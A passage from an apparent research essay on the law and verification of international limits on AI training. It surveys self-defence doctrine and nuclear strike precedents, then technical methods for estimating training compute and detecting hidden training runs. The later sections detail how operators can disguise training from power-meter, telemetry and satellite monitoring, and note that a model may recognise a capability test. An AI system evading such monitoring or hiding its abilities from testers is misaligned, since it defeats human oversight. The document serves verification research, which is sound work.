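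A training run adjusts numbers on machines in the developer's own country, and people would normally have to take further steps before the result hurt anyone abroad. If the harm came through an accident, lawyers would probably not call it an attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice treated it as relevant whether Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. A company that loses control of a model intends no such harm, and its government may not even know about the run.

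The opposing argument starts from the size of the danger. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and would use force to prevent it. *Article XII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter for this purpose.

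Lawyers have made comparable arguments about other weapons. Deeks reports Christopher Greenwood's view that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent when a conventional attack would not, because the victim could not protect its people once the attack had begun. Deeks adds that cyberattacks may arrive so fast that a state that waits until it has no time to deliberate will be hit before it can respond. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein would allow a state to use force once its enemy has committed itself to an attack in an apparently irrevocable way.

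These arguments could cover a narrow range of cases. Suppose a government is training a system to disable a rival's nuclear forces, has decided to use it, and could do so within minutes of finishing the run. The rival could defend itself only during the run, and a lawyer who accepts the last-window view could call force lawful. But the argument depends on the decision to use the system, because Greenwood relaxes the requirement that an attack be imminent but still requires an attack. Most training runs involve no such decision. The hypothetical laboratory with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe has not decided to attack anyone, so only the preventive view could give a rival state the right to bomb it.

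Governments could agree on new rules for how states develop military technology in peacetime. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises existing law for neglecting this stage and concentrating on the start and conduct of war.

### Sabotage below the use of force

Corn and Jensen think international law leaves much more room for sabotage. Their main example is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. They think this probably isn't a use of force, and if it isn't, the saboteur's government doesn't need to prove self-defence.

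Their argument weakens as the physical damage increases. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malicious code that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, was a use of force, although no state has officially called it one. If hackers disabled the cooling in a data centre and its chips burned, the operation would resemble Stuxnet more than data poisoning.

Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. According to Corn and Jensen, whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions, the operation might be illegal, but a carefully limited one that only impeded China's progress might not be. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because a government that threatens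 a rival's training runs to make it abandon a project is trying to dictate the rival's actions. The government could avoid the problem by keeping the sabotage secret, but secret sabotage would not deter anyone.

Governments also disagree about whether a cyber intrusion can be illegal simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that a strict rule would protect a country from foreign hackers but also restrict what its own hackers may do abroad. A state that leads in AI and wants to be able to sabotage its rivals has reasons to argue for and against such a rule.

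A government whose sabotage breaks one of these rules may still have a defence. It can call the operation a countermeasure, but only if it was responding to an earlier wrong, and Corn and Jensen think AI research usually isn't one. It can also plead necessity, a different doctrine from Oakley's, under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. It must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The plea can never excuse a breach of the ban on force. But it does not require anyone to have intended harm, so it fits the case of a careful developer with a dangerous run much better than self-defence does.

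### Osirak, 1981

Governments have often had to judge intentions from equipment that has both peaceful and military uses. The best-known cases involve nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, which can serve a power industry or a bomb programme.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor nearing completion outside Baghdad. Iraq was building it openly and had admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Israel concluded that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. It claimed self-defence, saying it had to strike before the reactor started up. According to most accounts, the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, although McMahan believed that nobody had died.

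The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Deeks attributes the criticism partly to a belief that Iraq's programme had not yet become a tangible threat. The condemnation still matters to governments. In June 2025, Iran cited the resolution in its own complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

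Historians still disagree about what the raid achieved. Its defenders say that it closed the plutonium route and left Saddam Hussein without a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But after Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium instead. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards the option of a bomb without having firmly decided to build one, and that the attack prompted the decision. If so, Israel was right about what Iraq might become able to do, but it acted before Iraq had decided to build a bomb and contributed to that decision.

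### Iraq, 2003

By 2002, Iraq had spent years obstructing inspectors and could not account for all the chemical and biological weapons it claimed to have destroyed. American agencies had also found that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which can be made into centrifuge rotors for enriching uranium or into bodies for artillery rockets. Most of the agencies took the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else.

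The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by citing earlier Security Council resolutions, though the preventive doctrine of 2002 shaped the Bush administration's public case. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war. On 7 March, thirteen days before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

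The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that it had found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented those judgements with unjustified certainty, and that peaceful options had not run out.

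The inference about intent was partly right. The Survey Group believed that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he kept others uncertain about his arsenal partly to deter Iran. But Iraq was not making preparations, and the inspectors in Iraq had judged the state of its nuclear programme more accurately than the analysts who worked from records of its purchases.

### Syria, 2007

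In September 2007, Israel bombed a building near al Kibar in eastern Syria. The CIA later said publicly that it was a nearly finished reactor, probably built with North Korean help. American officials had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush later wrote that he had declined Israel's request to bomb the site for this reason. Israel had much the same evidence but considered the reactor enough to justify a strike.

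Israel offered no legal justification for its strike on the Syrian reactor at the time, and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Hardly any government criticised the strike, although it did not meet the *Caroline* test because Syria was some way from producing material for a bomb and even further from having one. Deeks mentions several possible reasons for the silence: Syria had few friends, it had built the reactor secretly, and the design was less suited to peaceful use than Iraq's. She also suggests that states may have become more tolerant of early strikes against weapons of mass destruction, but warns that one example cannot prove it.

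The IAEA found uranium particles at the site, and in 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The strike seems to have ended the project.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders knew far more about Iran's programme when the bombing started in June 2025. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and the 2015 nuclear deal had limited Iran to 3.67%.

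The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so the most enriched part of the stockpile could have supplied about ten:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6.

The evidence of intent was much less clear. In its director general's statement of 9 June, the IAEA (2025) concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But the agency saw "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing in secret, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. American intelligence reports from early 2025 suggested that Iran could turn its stockpile into weapon-usable uranium within days, but said that it had not decided to build a warhead and was at least a year from putting one on a missile.

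Governments drew opposite conclusions from the agency's findings. Iran argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of evidence of military diversion confirmed that its programme was peaceful. On 12 June, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating fully over undeclared material and sites.

Israel attacked the next day, and called this the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) justified the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel. The American government concluded that Iran's claims of peaceful intent could not be true, citing decades of Iranian attacks and threats, and uranium enrichment beyond what a civilian power industry needs. At the Security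 Council, only Israel clearly supported the strikes, while China, Russia, Pakistan and several others doubted or denied that they were legal.

The bombing badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, and Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the 60% uranium had survived. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The disruption also prevented an inspection planned for 13 June at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant only the day before, and inspectors still don't know exactly where it is.

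The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) argued that anyone judging whether the threat was imminent had to consider Iran's conduct over decades. It also claimed that Iran was building missiles to shield the revival of its nuclear programme, but offered no figures or inspection findings. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* criticised the letter.

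Decades of hostility are a good reason to distrust a government, but they do not explain why a threat has become imminent this month when the same record existed five years earlier. The United States also described both operations as part of an armed conflict already under way. Some lawyers accept that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show that a new attack is imminent, though its use of force must still be necessary and proportionate. A state could not make this argument if it was at peace with the country whose training run it wanted to stop.

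The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency could say nothing about the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but in November the agency had still not regained access to the bombed sites, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that Iran told the agency inspections could not restart while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. A government that expects inspectors' findings to be followed by bombing has a strong reason to keep inspectors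 out.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In all four cases, the attackers treated the ability to build weapons, or signs of that ability, as evidence of a plan to have them. Where that evidence fell short, they relied on the regime's hostility, secrecy or past offences. This reasoning was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003, the one clear false alarm. Syria's reactor was real, though its military purpose was never proved. Osirak and Iran are harder to classify, because each government was acquiring the means to make a bomb but had apparently not decided to make one. Whether those strikes were responses to false alarms depends on whether the danger lay in the means to make a bomb or in the decision to make one.

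The effects on the programmes were just as mixed. The Syrian strike apparently ended the project. The Osirak raid stopped one route to a bomb but may have sped up work on another, and Iraq had no active nuclear programme when it was later invaded. In Iran, bombing halted enrichment at the known plants but also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of what remained. Nobody can yet say whether it has made an Iranian bomb less likely.

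There are too few cases to give a reliable rate of false alarms, and they are not a fair sample. They leave out the occasions when a government considered a strike and held back. In the early 1960s, for instance, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964 but has never used one in war. Iraq in 2003, the clearest false alarm, is also the only case in which the attackers occupied the country and could search it and question its scientists, so there may be other false alarms that remain unconfirmed. All the targets were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so the cases show little about striking a country that can retaliate on the same scale.

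The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. The IAEA can report how much uranium a country has declared, how far the country has enriched it and roughly how many bombs it could make. Governments accept the units of measurement even when they disagree about the country's purpose. The size of a training run can also be stated precisely, in FLOP, but there is no agreed way to convert that figure into a number of possible victims or a date by which the model will be dangerous. Uranium enriched to 60% has little plausible civilian use, whereas the largest commercial training runs may need as much computing as a military one.

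Inspectors also have a baseline for uranium, because states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. No comparable body inspects training runs. The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kg of Iran's uranium, but Iran cannot duplicate it the way a developer can copy a model's weights.

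## What computing power reveals about a training run

Outsiders can observe the chips and electricity used in a large training run more easily than its code or purpose. They can use these observations to estimate the run's total FLOP, AI's closest equivalent to a weight of enriched uranium. The usefulness of FLOP as evidence depends on whether outsiders can measure it in time to intervene and how closely it tracks the finished model's capabilities.

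### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

Someone who knows the design of the model can use this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is a count of operations. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, which adds four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

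6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only the weights in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such designs raise questions about which compute a regulator should count.

An outsider more often has to use the earlier hardware formula, with each chip's sustained speed split into two terms:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

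Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format often used for training. At 40% utilisation, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Term | What an outsider can observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | The developer's statements and records | The developer controls them |
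| Number of chips | Sales records, cloud contracts, satellite images | Owners can resell chips or split orders |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's specifications | It depends on the number format |
| Utilisation | Power draw, counters on the chips, network traffic | The same power can support different amounts of work |
| Time | Power draw, cloud billing records | A run can stop and resume elsewhere |

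Sales records cover a large share of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is or what it is being used for.

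Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A customer can hide a large training run by splitting it among several providers, so that each sees only a small job. A government that controls its own data centres can hide one even more easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors probably could not recognise training by its size, because such a government can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent.

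Network traffic could help inspectors check what the operator declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The design is still schematic, and it depends on records that the operator keeps.

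Power draw seems more promising, because every operation uses energy and an inspector can own the meter. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore run its declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format.

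This is an upper bound, and no real schedule may reach it, but one designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 when the inspectors had the most access, including the ability to run the declared work again under observed conditions. Even that leaves a lot of room at a big site. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s for 29 days (2.5 million seconds), the meter could not exclude

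0.059 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × (2.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations.

### How quickly a run can cross a limit

The table below assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Two of the totals, 10²² and 10²⁴, are limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Another, 10²⁶, was the threshold for reporting to the US government under an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

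| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. An agency that read the meters once a month would learn of this weeks later, by which time the developer could have copied the weights elsewhere. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach the same total, so an inspector would have plenty of time to find them.

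Crossing a limit does no harm in itself. The limit only marks the amount of computation at which its drafters think the risk becomes serious, and a model that passes 10²⁴ FLOP overnight may still be weeks from completion. But if the limit is meant to prevent models trained with that much computation from existing, a government monitoring a large data centre has to act on the developer's preparations, before the training run crosses the limit.

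Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its limit in FLOP per second, which restricts the speed of computation instead of the total. Such a limit applies to a site's capacity before any run begins, so inspectors don't have to catch the run in progress. But it also covers every company that uses a large data centre only to serve customers. This would cause so many false alarms that no automatic response harsher than registration, monitoring equipment or a duty to announce runs in advance would make sense.

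### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a compute agreement into controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They expect this search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute limit falls. New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked all new production, they would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

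Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and might fail below that. A site just large enough for analysts to recognise reliably could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A site with 1,000 H100s, which might look like any other commercial building, would take a month.

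Epoch AI has used images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. A determined search could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, while intelligence agencies also have informers and intercepted messages. But most of the owners had made no effort to hide their sites, so Epoch's success is weak evidence of how often a search would miss a concealed one.

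*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding infrared images, records from the suppliers of specialised data-centre parts, and inspections of suspicious sites. It says these methods would probably work poorly against a site that is underwater or otherwise hidden and whose operators keep its secrets well.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in an undersea data center, but only under demanding conditions. Few factories make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so other states would have a good chance of noticing the construction. The finished site would be much harder to detect, although maintenance might still reveal it.

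Chips are easier to install secretly in mines and ordinary industrial buildings than underwater, because the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and the staff attract no attention. Once completed, however, these sites may be easier to find than underwater ones. With any of these designs, an intelligence service that waits for a training run to start may have missed its best chance of finding the site.

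### Telling training from other uses

Inspectors at a known site still have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. Most proposals would let companies continue to serve customers, so chip activity alone does not show that a model is being trained. Training has an observable signature because it involves a backward pass and updates to the weights, which inference does not. Several studies in 2026 tested whether inspectors could detect that signature when the operator tries to hide it.

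In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine types of chip. Their classifier, a program that learned from labelled examples, identified training with 98.2% accuracy.

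They then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a version of the classifier trained without that family. It caught training spread across several chips at least 99.6% of the time. The hardest cases came from an evader who had studied the inner workings of an earlier version, and the retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these. In one such disguise, the evader kept training while a copy of the classifier gave a low probability of training, and switched to other work when the probability rose.

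These results assume that operators report the counter readings honestly. An operator who controls the software can send false readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware in the chips, of a kind that is not yet ready to deploy.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly because updating the weights, a step limited by the speed of the chip's memory, draws less power than the steps around it.

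The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When the classifier learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in every case but one. The exception mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and so needs only a very short update. Detection in that case ranged from 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during the update raised detection to at least 98%.

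Both classifiers need examples of training, so they may fail against a disguise nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a method that uses recordings of only permitted work and flags anything that looks different. In tests on one H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

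The method depends on the original recordings containing only permitted work. Kimpson used one set to teach the program what permitted work looks like and another, of 340 five-second windows, to set the level at which it raises an alarm. When he added 18 windows of training to the second set, the program missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. Inspectors can test such a program by running known training to see if it reacts, but this one would have passed because it still caught ordinary training.

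False alarms also become a problem at scale. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine the signals before acting on them, and nobody has shown how well that works at a real site. Kimpson's test model also had 168 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a large commercial model.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be cheaper than a probe on each chip. Large training runs usually alternate between computing, which draws more power, and exchanging results between chips, which draws less. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapted a method from sonar that tracks the cycle as it speeds up or slows down. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five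 minutes of data, if the meter took at least two readings a second.

There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The team therefore combined the evidence over a day and set the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 0.1%. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per cycle hid a substantial share of runs. The best version escaped detection for a full day in 13% of cases. It did not slow the chips, but in small experiments it made learning less efficient, so the developer needed 93% more compute for the same result.

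These figures come from simulated power data, because the team had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. They built the inference simulation themselves and had not checked it against real traces. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of prompts, may have a similar rhythm. An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge on every cycle, and might have installed them anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors could counter this by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

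### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signal

None of these four studies lists reinforcement learning among the types of training it tested. This is a serious gap, because most of the computation in reinforcement learning looks like inference. The model has to generate many attempts at a task, called rollouts, before each update of its weights.

*History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollouts took 91% of reinforcement-learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could be up to about 16,000 tokens long. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. In a small example from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning used most of the computing needed to adapt the model. The main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the other stages combined.

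Developers can also generate rollouts and update weights on separate machines. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which a small group of machines updated the weights while a larger group generated rollouts, which a separate cluster scored. A probe on a rollout machine would never record a weight update. The classifier could correctly label most chips as running inference, and an inspector relying on those labels would still miss the training run.

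Some differences between reinforcement learning and serving customers could still be detected. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that customers send requests at unpredictable times, whereas a training program launches rollouts in batches and often returns to the same tasks. The model that customers use also stays fixed for long periods, while a model in training keeps changing. Inspectors with access to the network inside the data centre might therefore notice new weights moving repeatedly from one group of machines to another, though a developer who trained only a small set of extra weights would have much less to send.

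Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware formula less reliable. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on each token, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But it may take 90% of the time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. An outsider who assumed the usual 40% utilisation could estimate a total number of operations several times too high.

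Some researchers conclude that rules should cover inference too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control inference and finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools. But those tools poorly cover capable operators who refuse to cooperate, the case that matters most to a rival state.

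### How a fixed limit ages

A limit in FLOP also becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold reduction takes ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years. Estimates of *r* vary widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, which is roughly a factor of 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) used scores from many tests of ability and estimated a factor of about 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, suggested a much higher figure. Scher was measuring how quickly later developers can match an ability that someone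 else has already achieved.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years |

The highest rate is the most uncertain, but it may be the most relevant to a treaty, which has to stop followers as well as leaders. With a tenfold saving, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what had taken 10,000 chips the same time. The run would then need only a site that satellites might miss, rather than one they can reliably find.

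Even among the leading models, one trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5*, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, where it could make faster gains at the time. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have judged the weaker one more dangerous. Epoch expected this reversal to be temporary because OpenAI would eventually scale up post-training too.

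Governments can lower the limit as training methods improve, and the draft treaty allows for this. But each reduction subjects more developers and smaller sites to the limit, including some sites that satellites cannot find. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would keep the limit useful for longer but require inspectors to monitor researchers as well as chips.

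### What compute shows about preparation, urgency and intent

Compute is strong evidence of preparation, because acquiring 100,000 AI chips takes deliberate effort. Finding a large site shows that its owner could start a very large run. A developer with 1,000 H100s would need at least eight years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a reliable count of a country's chips can rule out a very large run, but not a smaller one that begins with stolen or published weights.

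Computing power gives only partial evidence of how urgent it is to intervene in a training run. Once inspectors know a site's capacity, they can calculate the earliest date on which a run there could pass a given total of computation. But nobody knows which total makes a model dangerous, and the calculation leaves out irreversible steps such as publishing the model's weights.

Compute is weak evidence of intent, because commercial and hostile projects can use the same chips. Concealment is stronger evidence, especially if it takes substantial resources. An operator that disguises a run, even though doing so nearly doubles the compute required, probably knows that someone would object to it. But the operator may be hiding a commercial secret or protecting the site from attack.

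The best defence of compute limits is that they can serve as a first filter, which is how Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) recommend using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The filter selects models for closer examination but doesn't establish that they are dangerous. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, when the finished model's abilities can't yet be tested, and outsiders can check that estimate at least roughly. Because very large runs are expensive, a high limit also affects few companies.

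A compute limit that raises many false alarms is acceptable if it only triggers a request for documents or an inspection, but it cannot justify a strike. Missed dangers are harder to deal with, because a regulator who treated every run below the limit as safe would have no reason to investigate a thief fine-tuning stolen weights on a few dozen chips.

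## What code, data and company records reveal about purpose

Beneficial and criminal training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, as Yonadav Shavit observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). An inspector with access to a company can read the code and data, and the plans, budgets and messages of the people behind the run. Different records help show whether a developer intends to harm people, build a forbidden system, or continue despite a known grave risk.

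### What an inspector could read

Training code shows how a model learns but reveals little about what the model is for, because most developers pre-train language models with the same objective. Code is better evidence when a rule bans a particular method, because it can help prove that a developer intended to build something forbidden. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could screen the code of high-risk companies and report only suspected breaches, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system screened all the code and that nobody could trick it.

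The tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning are more revealing, because the developer has to specify what counts as success. If the tasks reward a model for causing blackouts in a simulation of a neighbouring country's electricity grid, that is strong evidence that the developer intends to cause harm, or at least to be able to cause it. If the model practises on generic networks instead, the developer might be selling security tests. Tasks that reward a model for improving the training of other models point to automated AI research, which matters for the second kind of intent if a rule forbids such research.

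Datasets are useful mainly when they are specialised. An auditor who finds a large collection of texts on exploiting software flaws learns which dangerous abilities to test for, but not whether the developer means to attack networks or defend them. A developer that removes papers on making viruses more transmissible has evidently foreseen a danger and acted on it. Scher mentions a possible rule that would limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A company making an ordinary coding assistant would probably exceed the code limit, so a breach would prove little about purpose.

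Tests of saved checkpoints show what a model can do, whatever its developer wants. A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence of an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out, or the model may have recognised the test. Scher says nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. If an agreement restricted both compute and research, he would look for improvements that a company's declared work could not explain, but treat them only as a reason to investigate further.

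Checkpoint tests are more useful for establishing what the developer knew. If managers read on Monday that a checkpoint can break into hospital networks, and they resume training on Tuesday without new safeguards, they can't claim ignorance. An inspector therefore needs the test scores, the dates of the tests and the names of those who saw the results.

Internal forecasts can also show what managers knew about the risk before any test is possible. If managers read a memo estimating a 5% chance of catastrophe and then approved the run, the memo is strong evidence that they knew of the danger. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence if nobody did the analysis to support it.

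Budgets are harder to fake, because banks and suppliers keep their own records of payments. If a company says it is designing drugs but employs no chemists and pays no laboratory, an inspector should doubt its story. Messages are often franker than formal documents but easier to misread. Someone who searches a million of them will find jokes, boasts and gloomy predictions. An alarming message matters more if its author controlled the run and acted on it.

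### How to check a claimed training record

A developer could hand over clean code and data that it never actually used. Shavit's solution was to have AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and to have developers keep enough information to show how each run produced those weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out and tested ways to check such a record. With later refinements, the procedure looks like this:

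1. Before training, the developer runs the dataset through a public formula to get a number, which then determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one example would change the whole order.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the settings, and a list of the data it used between each checkpoint and the next.
3. The developer deposits a hash of each checkpoint with the inspector. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would produce a different code.
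4. The inspector then picks segments of the run at random, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones to get right.
5. For each chosen segment, the inspector loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two results will not match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

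error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance moved from the starting checkpoint.

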